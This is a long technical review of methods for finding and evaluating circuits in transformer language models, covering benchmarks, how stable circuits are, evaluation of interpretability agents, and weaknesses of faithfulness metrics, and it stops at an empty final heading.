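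Tracr stores each program variable in its own perpendicular directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching one component therefore affects only the operations that use its output, and an interaction can arise only if one of them also uses something else that differs between the prompts, such as when it compares two counts. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the interaction moved Name Mover 9.9 from first place to twelfth.

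A method that scores components one at a time can therefore succeed on most Tracr programs without having to handle a backup. The count covers only the compiled programs, so it doesn't show how large the interactions are in the networks that InterpBench trains.

### Comparing methods on ordinary models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, compares methods on trained language models. Its circuit track has twelve combinations of model and task, including IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, in models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Most of these have no agreed circuit to check against, so MIB measures faithfulness instead. For a circuit made of the k highest-ranked components or edges,

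faithfulness(k) = (LD_k − LD_0) / (LD_all − LD_0)

where LD is the logit difference when everything outside the circuit has its corrupted value. MIB plots this against circuit size and reports the area under the curve, called CPR. A method whose circuits matched the full model at every size would score about 1.

Three teams entered eight methods in a 2025 competition on MIB, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports notable gains from combining methods. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), from one of the teams, averaged the edge scores of several methods or took their minimum or maximum. It also used EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower and more precise method. Combining all of these worked best. Averaging can remove errors that differ between methods but not errors they share.

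By September 2026, a method called MAttr led the leaderboard by a wide margin. Arora and colleagues report an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry. MAttr learns a score s for every component. Each training step picks a random circuit size k and replaces each component's output with

α × (its own output) + (1 − α) × (its corrupted value), where α = σ(s + c)

The function σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and MAttr sets c so that the values of α add up to k. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to preserve the behaviour. Because k varies, a single ranking has to work for circuits of every size. After one step, the expected scores are equivalent to a form of integrated gradients, but further training lets the scores reflect how components work together.

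Circuits that behaved like the model would have a CPR of about 1, so circuits with a CPR of 5.6 must often produce a much larger logit difference than the full model does. One way to achieve this is to leave out components that oppose the right answer, such as the Negative Name Movers, and training MAttr to maximise the logit difference encourages this.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has this flaw and gives most of its weight to large circuits. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because its last circuit is the whole model. They propose a second measure, compactness, which counts how often a circuit ranks the right answer above the wrong one and gives more weight to small circuits. MAttr and integrated gradients scored similarly on compactness, and which did better depended on the type of component.

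*Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) finds that MAttr's higher CPR comes mostly from overshooting the full model. It proposes JuntaLearner and compares it with MAttr using CMD, which penalises circuits for doing better than the model as well as worse. When 1 − CMD is summed over the twelve combinations, JuntaLearner scores 9.1 out of a possible 12 and MAttr scores 1.0. However, MAttr's average faithfulness rose earlier than JuntaLearner's as the circuits grew.

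MAttr is best by far if the goal is a large logit difference, and JuntaLearner is if the goal is to match the model. Each result comes from the winning method's own developers. JuntaLearner's result is for circuits made of whole components, while MAttr's leaderboard score is for circuits made of edges.

JuntaLearner also did better than exact noising of each component on one of the paper's summaries of faithfulness, so better gradient estimates of single patches would not be enough to produce the best circuits. However, Arora and colleagues did find signs of estimation error. The weaker gradient methods disagreed with MAttr mainly about MLP layers rather than attention heads, while exact patching gave a ranking close to MAttr's.

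### Published circuits as an answer key

Search methods can also be tested on ordinary models by comparing their results with published circuits. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a single policy to prune edges from GPT-2 small on twelve behaviours, then applied it to new ones. For six behaviours with published circuits, the policy's circuits contained 42 of the 44 published heads. This count doesn't include false positives, and the circuits had 480 to 1,175 edges, enough to include many other heads. The policy also starts from EAP-IG's 3,000 highest-ranked edges, so it can't recover any edge outside that set.

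Testing an AI agent on a published circuit has a further problem, because the agent may have already read the published explanation. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from 2025. They gave it the components of a published circuit and asked it to work out what each one does. The agent could use the logit lens, activation patching and attention measurements. After each round, it proposed several hypotheses and designed new experiments. Claude then grouped components with similar functions, and GPT-5 judged whether the explanations matched those of the human researchers.

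The evaluation covered six circuits from earlier studies, including the IOI circuits in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The agent used an average of 14.2 tool calls per component, and its explanations often matched the published ones. But a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered once did about as well.

Some disagreements pointed to problems in the reference labels. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a Previous Token head. On 150 samples of ordinary text, the head gave the previous token its highest attention in only 42% of cases.

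Agreement was also hard to interpret because Claude could already recall much of the IOI circuit. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the circuit without giving it experimental results or web access, it correctly listed the Name Mover, S-Inhibition and Induction heads by number, but added two wrong heads to the Duplicate Token class. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled part of the circuit.

Nothing in the agent's work made this obvious, because the agent never mentioned recognising the task, mostly used its own terms, and gave imperfect explanations. For a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, Claude said it didn't know the published findings, but it guessed a similar algorithm. A correct explanation may therefore be a good guess even when the model hasn't memorised the circuit.

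To see whether the agent used its evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the IOI results with randomly shuffled ones:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy changed little at lower noise levels but dropped substantially when α was above 0.7. The drop means the agent can't have relied on memory alone. At lower noise levels, it might have filled in the answer from memory or recovered the pattern from partly shuffled data.

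Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require a known correct answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They swap the weights that control where the heads attend and, separately, the weights that control what the heads write. They use the average change in output as the distance between the two heads. A silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1, then measures how well a grouping keeps similar heads together and different heads apart.

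| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Single-answer system, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored higher than random ones on every task, which is some evidence that the distance is meaningful. In GPT-2 small, groupings with higher scores agreed more closely with the published IOI groups (rank correlation 0.74), but in Pythia-160M there was almost no relationship (0.03). The test also checks only which heads belong together, so an agent could group the Name Movers correctly and still describe them wrongly.

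### Errors inherited from patching and errors added by gradients

The toy circuits can help us tell the two kinds of error apart. To calculate gradients, we need formulas that also work between 0 and 1, so we define the OR circuit as min(A + B, 1) and the AND circuit as max(A + B − 1, 0). The table gives the score of A in each circuit and the score of x in the saturation example.

| Circuit | Noising | Denoising | Gradient on clean run | Gradient on corrupted run | Average along the path |
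|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Saturation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In the OR and AND circuits, the gradient estimates exactly match what patching would show. They therefore also depend on the direction of patching, so a gradient on the clean run misses redundant components just as noising does. In the saturation example, patching is correct in both directions, and the error comes from the gradient estimate.

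Averaging along the path removes the error from saturation and also gives A some credit in both of the other circuits. But EAP-IG did poorly at finding backup heads in GPT-2 small, where Gong and colleagues found that it ranked the eight documented backups with a ROC-AUC of 0.581, below plain attribution patching at 0.650 and also below ablating heads one at a time. The path goes from one prompt to another and never removes the Name Movers while leaving the rest of the model on the clean prompt.

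The corrections in AtP* helped only slightly. The method's average precision, which depends more on the top of the ranking, was 0.098, compared with about 0.06 expected from a random ranking. AtP* aims to estimate the effect of a single patch more accurately, but even the exact effect would not identify these heads.

Researchers can detect the added errors by patching some components exactly, including a random sample of those with low scores. If the exact effects are much larger than the estimates, the gradients caused the error. This check misses inherited errors, because the exact patch is misleading too. To find those, researchers need a different intervention, such as patching in the other direction or removing a suspected main component and scoring the rest again. Gradient methods take little enough compute to repeat after many such removals.

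## Different circuits found for the same behaviour

Search methods return a single circuit, which researchers tend to call "the" circuit for the task. This assumes that no other circuit would have passed the same tests. Checking every candidate is possible in a tiny network but not in a language model.

### Counting every explanation of a toy network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for circuits in networks that compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them got every answer right.

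They then looked for ways to read each of these circuits as a set of logic gates. There are several ways to build XOR, for instance

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

An interpretation assigns a gate to each neuron. It is valid if each neuron's activations separate the inputs for which its gate outputs 1 from those for which it outputs 0. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

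Starting from an algorithm also failed to give a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. They found 159 ways to match steps to neurons with perfect IIA, the score used with DAS, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the count left out the densest circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

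One defence is that an explanation need not be unique if it lets researchers predict and control the network. Wu, Geiger and colleagues used it in reply to the charge that DAS finds illusions. This defence works for some purposes, but researchers who rely on it can no longer claim to know which algorithm the network runs.

Sparsity didn't single out one explanation in these experiments, so preferring the simplest would not have settled the choice. One extra neuron is also a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm. Stricter criteria look more promising, because the 85 circuits were selected only for accuracy and a completeness test would probably rule out some of them.

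The problem may be specific to toy networks. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who believes this should explain why it would disappear at scale, but one of their own results gives the view some support. When they trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. A language model also uses the same weights for many tasks, so it may have fewer explanations too.

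### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looks for the same problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt consists of five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model has to predict the target. The words are random, so the same rule applies whether they are common or rare.

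The researchers sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and matched the bands for word length. A fifth, control condition drew words from all four bands. For each model and condition, they ran ACDC on three freshly sampled sets of prompts, which gave 75 circuits.

The models appear at first to use different circuits for rare and common words. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words had more edges than those for common words. In the largest model, circuits found on the two rarer word-frequency bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common bands, while circuits found on the common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones.

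The table compares the circuits' edges. Overlap is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either (the Jaccard index). The core is the set of edges found in all five conditions, and band-specific edges are those found in only one.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Share of circuit accuracy kept by the core | Gain on other bands as a share of gain on own band |
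|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 97% |

Circuits found using different sets of prompts from the same band overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands.

The last column shows the effect of adding one band's specific edges to the core. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band the edges came from and by 0.733 on the others. Edges that seem specific to rare words therefore help almost as much with common ones. The researchers call this phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits differ in structure without a matching difference in what they compute.

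The core alone does badly in the larger models because ACDC keeps different edges on different runs, and few edges appear in all five conditions. Keeping the edges found in at least three conditions recovers at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy in every model above 70M.

A small advantage for the band's own edges remained, between 0.016 and 0.029 in accuracy. The researchers attribute it to resample ablation, since it disappeared under zero ablation and was not statistically significant under mean ablation. This evidence is weak because zero ablation left the three largest models with almost no accuracy to compare, and under mean ablation the advantage in those models was larger, at 0.05 to 0.07.

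The researchers also tested the full models without using any circuit. They copied the residual stream at the last token from one prompt into another and checked whether the model gave the first prompt's answer. In the models above 70M, it gave that answer at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether the two prompts came from the same band or different bands. But copying worked best in the last quarter of each model's layers, where the model may already have computed the answer. The test therefore shows that the bands share a format for the answer, but gives less evidence about how the model computes it.

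### Keeping an edge or keeping its source

These results depend on testing exactly the edges that the search selected. Suppose heads B and C both read head A's output from the residual stream, but the circuit contains only the edge from A to B. In edge-level evaluation, B receives A's clean output and C receives the corrupted one. Source-level evaluation keeps all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, so C also receives the clean output, even though the search discarded the edge from A to C.

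Most circuit studies use source-level evaluation, which can score a circuit much higher than edge-level evaluation does. In Pythia-1.4B, the core scored 0.12 at edge level and 85 percentage points higher at source level. In Pythia-70M, the gap was 22 points. The core gains from source-level evaluation because it is missing many edges that this evaluation puts back. A complete circuit in Pythia-1.4B already scores about 0.88 at edge level, so source-level evaluation can raise its score much less.

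Source-level evaluation would have made the core look nearly sufficient. It fairly tests whether a set of components is sufficient, but it can't support a claim about particular connections.

### A model with two real mechanisms

To check whether these tests would detect a real difference in mechanism between two conditions, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. If the prompt began with one cue, the model had to find an earlier copy of the last token and repeat what followed it. If it began with the other, the model had to ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the last token in a memorised table.

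Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised table, and ablating MLP layers did the reverse. The researchers used these six because they had established through ablation that the two rules used separate mechanisms before they began searching for circuits.

The overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Circuits for the same rule worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts, but circuits for different rules had an accuracy of only 0.577 on the other rule, where choosing at random between the two rules' answers would give 0.5. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. So the tests can detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct. Two mechanisms that compete inside an ordinary language model might be harder to tell apart.

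A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement also found circuits that had different edges but transferred broadly. Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and common-word circuits transferred better in four of the five models, so the asymmetry on the copying task doesn't seem to be general.

The study covers one model family, two tasks and one kind of variation. The transfer test can reliably detect an own-band advantage only if it is at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. ACDC kept or removed each edge at all token positions together. If two bands used the same edge at different positions, their circuits would transfer well and the tests would miss the difference. The tests also could not detect bands that use different features within the same component.

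### How much a circuit changes with the sample

Repeated searches disagree partly because an edge matters more on some prompts than on others. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, used exact patching to measure the effect of every edge in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A circuit is built from averages of these scores, so edges near the cut-off can enter or leave the circuit when the prompts change.

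The researchers then ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about a billion parameters, using three tasks including IOI. They repeated the search on 100 bootstrap samples, each made by drawing prompts at random from the same dataset with replacement. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561. Circuits found on paraphrased prompts had an average overlap of 0.799. The higher average doesn't show that paraphrasing matters less than resampling, because it leaves out the subject-verb task, whose prompts the researchers didn't paraphrase.

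Changing a method's settings can also change the circuit it finds. On the greater-than task, two configurations of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama model, and only three edges appeared in both.

This kind of disagreement is less informative when the circuits don't reproduce the model's answers. On IOI in that model, all seven configurations produced circuits of 3 to 12 edges, and each circuit's answer differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts. Unlike the Pythia results, their low overlap therefore doesn't show that several valid circuits exist. Méloux and colleagues make a related distinction between instability, which more data or better estimates might fix, and cases where several explanations fit equally well, as in the XOR networks. In those cases, even unlimited data wouldn't be enough to choose between them.

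Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that different kinds of variation have different causes. Some of the variation between samples comes from EAP-IG's formula, which multiplies an activation's total change by the average slope. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first half of the path between two prompts and from 0.9 to 1 in the second half. If the output's slope is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, the output rises by 0.9, but EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1 by the average slope of 0.5 and estimates a rise of 0.5.

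The CEAP method multiplies each slope by the change in the same step, which gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. In GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the circuits CEAP found overlapped across samples about as much as EAP-IG's did, or more.

They consider a second kind of variation mostly an artefact of the metric. A circuit that is faithful on average can have a terrible score on a single prompt. They measure this with

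U = |1 − Q_circuit / Q_model|

where Q is how much the output changes between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. Suppose Q is 0.8 for the model and 0.6 for the circuit, so that U is 0.25. On another prompt, Q is 0.01 for the model and 0.21 for the circuit, so U is 20. The circuit is off by 0.2 both times. In their experiments, extreme scores usually came from prompts where Q_model was close to zero, and the plain difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

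### The same task in another form

Wu and colleagues think circuits really do differ between sentence patterns. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the pattern of the sentence, with almost no overlap between the groups. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because the task can be phrased in endless ways.

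Low overlap can't establish this, as the Pythia circuits show. The circuits have to be tested on each other's prompts. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) ran this test on 32 variants of four tasks. For example, some variants added a third person to the IOI sentence, and others used letters instead of names. The researchers used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out tasks that a model did badly. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on another variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise.

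| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding (which object is in which box) | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

IOI circuits usually lost faithfulness on an altered form of the task. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of IOI variants transferred both ways. But a one-way transfer doesn't prove that there are two mechanisms, because the circuit for a harder variant may contain the circuit for an easier one. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, and even they had a median overlap of 0.45. Overlap would not have helped to sort the other pairs, since the median was 0.54 for those that transferred both ways and 0.55 for those that transferred one way.

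Finding the same heads also does not guarantee that they perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites 2026 work by Franco and colleagues, who found that a Name Mover head can carry different internal signals in different sentence patterns while keeping its general role.

Faithfulness doesn't reveal such differences if the researcher pools the prompts. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by combining two unrelated tasks in Llama-3.1-8B.

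| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed prompts is faithful to both tasks, although neither task's own circuit works on the other task. Ninety-eight percent of the mixed-prompt circuit's edges also appeared in at least one of the two separate circuits. A researcher who believed all the prompts belonged to one task would have a faithful circuit and no sign that it combined two mechanisms.

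### Repeating the search and exchanging the circuits

A claim that a model uses separate mechanisms for two kinds of input needs more than two different circuits. The following check would have caught the error on the copying task:

1. Run the search several times for each kind of input, with fresh prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends at least three runs, and five for models with a billion parameters or more.
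2. Keep the edges that recur in most runs. Requiring an edge to appear every time is too strict when the search can choose between equivalent routes.
3. Test every circuit on every kind of input at edge level, and compare it with the circuit found on that input.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. This standard is reasonable for claims about individual edges but would be too strict for claims about what a circuit does. In the Pythia models above 70M, circuits from repeated runs on the same band had overlaps of only 0.39 to 0.59, but they did as well on each other's test prompts as on their own.

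The check also requires knowing which kinds of input to compare. Rai and colleagues propose automatically grouping prompts by which edges have high attribution scores, then finding a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs of variants where transfer failed in both directions, the method put the two variants mostly in different groups. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants, while random grouping produced such a split in two. On the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also gave the method the number of groups in advance.

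## Faithfulness scores that prefer the worse circuit

When repeated searches return different circuits, researchers usually keep the one with the highest faithfulness score. But the score depends on how they run the circuit as well as on what it contains. A circuit can score higher than another of the same size while matching the full model's answer less often.

### The choices that go into a score

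To score a circuit, researchers replace the activity of everything outside it and compare the resulting output with the full model's. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices involved in this scoring.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How finely to divide the model | Layers, heads, a head's separate query, key and value inputs, or neurons |
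| What to replace | Whole components (nodes), single connections (edges), or complete paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, the value on another prompt, or noise |
| Token positions | All of them, or only those that the circuit doesn't specify |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore clean values in a corrupted run |
| Which part to change | The circuit, or everything outside it |

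They compared seven earlier studies, including those behind the IOI circuit and ACDC, and no two had made the same six choices.

The last two choices can change what the test covers. A researcher can corrupt everything outside the circuit during a clean run, or restore the circuit's clean activations during a corrupted run. Either way, a high score means the circuit is enough to produce the answer. But in the second version, a restored head's output reaches every later component, including through connections the circuit leaves out, so the test can't support a claim about particular edges.

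Researchers also have to choose a measure and a way of averaging it. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.25 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit recovers 100% of the model's logit difference. Calculating the percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 300%, which average to 187.5%.

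### Published circuits under other settings

The IOI circuit's published score of 87% came from mean-ablating whole heads, except at the token positions where the circuit uses them. When Miller and colleagues changed the settings, some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%, which means that the circuit favoured the wrong name.

- Replacing edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. With the circuit's own token positions, the median was well over 100%. This setting best matches the published hypothesis, which specified edges.
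- Using values from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- Ignoring token positions lowered it.
- Calculating the averages from more sentences raised it, and so did averaging percentages instead of logit differences.

The score was also higher for sentences that begin "When John and Mary" than for those that begin "When Mary and John", where John is the repeated name in both. On single prompts, it occasionally reached tens of thousands of per cent, probably because of division by a logit difference close to zero, as Wu, Tonin and Cevher found. But scores varied widely even without these extremes, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points.

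Miller and colleagues found similar problems in two other circuits. One completes the docstring (documentation) of a Python function in a small attention-only model. Under edge-level ablation, this circuit did much better when the ablated activations were replaced with averages than with values from another prompt. The other circuit recalls which sport an athlete plays. Its accuracy was 0% with values from another prompt, because that prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and the replacement activations contained information about that sport. The researchers who found this circuit were looking for where the model recalls the fact and didn't claim to have the whole circuit, so the score doesn't refute their findings.

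Some of this variation is legitimate, because the replacement value helps define the task. Miller and colleagues show this with a compiled transformer that calculates the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One edge carries only the tokens' positions to an attention head. Positions are the same on every prompt, so the edge is unnecessary if its values are replaced with those from another prompt. Zero ablation removes the position information, which makes the edge essential. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuits as only the edges needed under replacement from another prompt, ACDC and two other methods recovered them perfectly.

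The same argument applies to whether an IOI circuit should include the parts that make the model output a name at all. It doesn't justify a score that depends on how many sentences were averaged. It also doesn't help with edges, where the description of the circuit already determines the right test and source-level evaluation inflated the scores in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

A larger circuit doesn't necessarily get a better score either. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores from 0.07 to 3.48, where 1 would mean that the circuit matches the model. The scores moved slowly, but not steadily, towards 1 as the researchers added features to their circuits.

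### Misranking

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the score at least puts circuits in the right order. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size, so neither could do better just by keeping more of the model. For each circuit S they calculated

F(S) = −(average KL divergence of the circuit's predictions from the model's), on 100 validation prompts

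Q(S) = share of answers that match the model's, on 100 other prompts

F is the faithfulness score, and higher is better for both. Q counts the model's mistakes as answers to reproduce, except on the greater-than task, where any later year is correct. If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W the one with the lower Q, the pair is misranked when

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

They calculated F with resample, mean and zero ablation. For Q, they always used resampling.

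In the first experiment, they made the circuits by hand to rule out errors from a search method. They started with a published circuit and swapped some of its components or edges for the same number from outside it, from a single swap up to 75% of the circuit. The table gives the share of misranked pairs and, in brackets, how many percentage points lower Q was on average for the higher-scoring circuit.

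| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On the greater-than task, choosing between circuits by their faithfulness under zero ablation was slightly worse than chance. But zero ablation isn't always the worst option, since mean ablation misranked more pairs of circuits on IOI.

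They also used ten InterpBench networks, whose circuits are known. In one, zero ablation misranked the known circuit and an edited version of it in 129 of 180 comparisons, with an average loss of 61 points.

The second experiment used circuits from four search methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. Geng and colleagues ran each method 30 times per task on different prompts and compared circuits from the same method. The results below are for the same four tasks as in the previous table.

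| Method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Changing the measure didn't solve the problem. Under resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of all these pairs, logit difference 16.4% and probability difference 17.6%. All three sometimes favoured the same worse circuit, so a circuit isn't necessarily better just because all three favour it.

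### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute this to context distortion, their term for the way replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it. Suppose a neuron in the circuit outputs ReLU(s + c − 1), where s is a signal between 0 and 1 and c is a constant 1 from a head outside the circuit. In the intact model, the neuron outputs s. Zero ablation sets c to 0, so the neuron outputs 0. A cruder circuit that doesn't need c could then score higher, even though it reproduces the model less well when c is present.

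To test the explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the second experiment. The two circuits in each pair differed in Q by at least half a percentage point, and the worse one had the higher score on both sets of prompts. They then restored some of the intact model's signals on connections outside the circuits, without changing the circuits, and checked whether the better circuit now scored higher.

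They grouped the excluded connections by the component that receives them and tried restoring 80%, 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the groups, with ten random selections at each level. A restoration counted as successful only if it corrected the order first on the validation prompts and then on the held-out prompts. They found a successful restoration for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that came from resampling. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups, which typically meant the excluded connections into a single component.

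These results show that the order of two circuits can depend on a few signals from outside them. They are weaker evidence that distortion caused the original errors. Each pair had up to 50 attempts, and if each restoration had an even chance of reversing the order, ten attempts would almost always include a success. The held-out prompts rule out restorations that worked only on the validation prompts, but not restorations that reverse the order for reasons unrelated to distortion. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no matched random controls. A useful control would be to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how often it reverses their order.

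### How much the misranking rates show

The held-out measure has the same weakness as the score it is meant to check, because Q also comes from running the circuit with everything else replaced. "Better" therefore means better under resampling. The 53.4% for the greater-than task is a disagreement between zero ablation and resampling, and it counts as an error by zero ablation only if we trust resampling. There is good reason to trust it here, because zero ablation removes constant outputs that later layers rely on. But a circuit that depends on a signal from outside it can score too low under both methods if that signal varies between prompts.

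F and Q measure different things even when both use resampling. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.52 and "John" 0.48. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, so its KL divergence from the model is only 0.002, but it answers "John". Another gives them 0.95 and 0.05, so it answers "Mary", but its divergence is 0.77. The second circuit scores better on Q, although the first is closer to what the model computes. Geng and colleagues accept that the two measures can legitimately disagree, but don't report how many of their misrankings are of this kind.

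Most of the misrankings under resampling were also very small. The circuits found by the four search methods on the four language-model tasks produced 959 misrankings, with a median difference in Q of 0.67 percentage points. Each circuit ran on 100 prompts with replacement values from three other prompts, so on three of the four tasks the median difference amounts to two answers out of 300. It could easily reverse on new prompts, and the definition of misranking doesn't require the difference to exceed sampling error. Only 36 of the 959 misrankings reached five points, which is 0.7% of all the pairs compared. Under zero ablation, 506 of 2,192 misrankings did.

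So the rates of 13.2% to 24.4% mostly show that faithfulness can't rank circuits that are nearly tied, which is expected when one method produced them all. The large losses occurred mainly under zero ablation, and one more set of runs, scoring the same circuits with resampling, would have revealed the disagreement.

Geng and colleagues say that their study also can't show which circuit is closer to the model's real mechanism. In nine of the ten InterpBench networks, the circuits found by EAP-IG had a higher average Q than the known circuit, and in the tenth they tied. If Q measured how well a circuit captures the mechanism, the known circuits would usually capture it less well than the ones EAP-IG found.

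### Hypothesis tests for circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tests single circuits against what an ideal circuit would do, rather than comparing circuits with each other.

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence:** after removing the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
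- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge that the researcher has just added at random.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The independence test can detect a mechanism that the circuit leaves out, which a faithfulness score can't do if the circuit is sufficient by itself. The minimality test detects surplus edges. In two of the circuits, Shi and colleagues could remove 20% of the edges with little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

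Passing these tests is less informative than failing them. In all three, a circuit passes unless the data show that it falls short, so a small sample makes passing easier. The equivalence test also doesn't account for the size of the differences between the circuit and the model, so a circuit whose logit difference is 5 too high on half the prompts and 5 too low on the rest would pass.

Failing all three tests doesn't make a circuit useless either. Shi and colleagues also propose more lenient tests, which compare a circuit with random ones, and they report that the published circuits are far from random. These tests take more computation because they require running many random circuits. The minimality test also requires a separate comparison for each edge, with a correction for the number of edges tested.

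### Looking for the worst prompts

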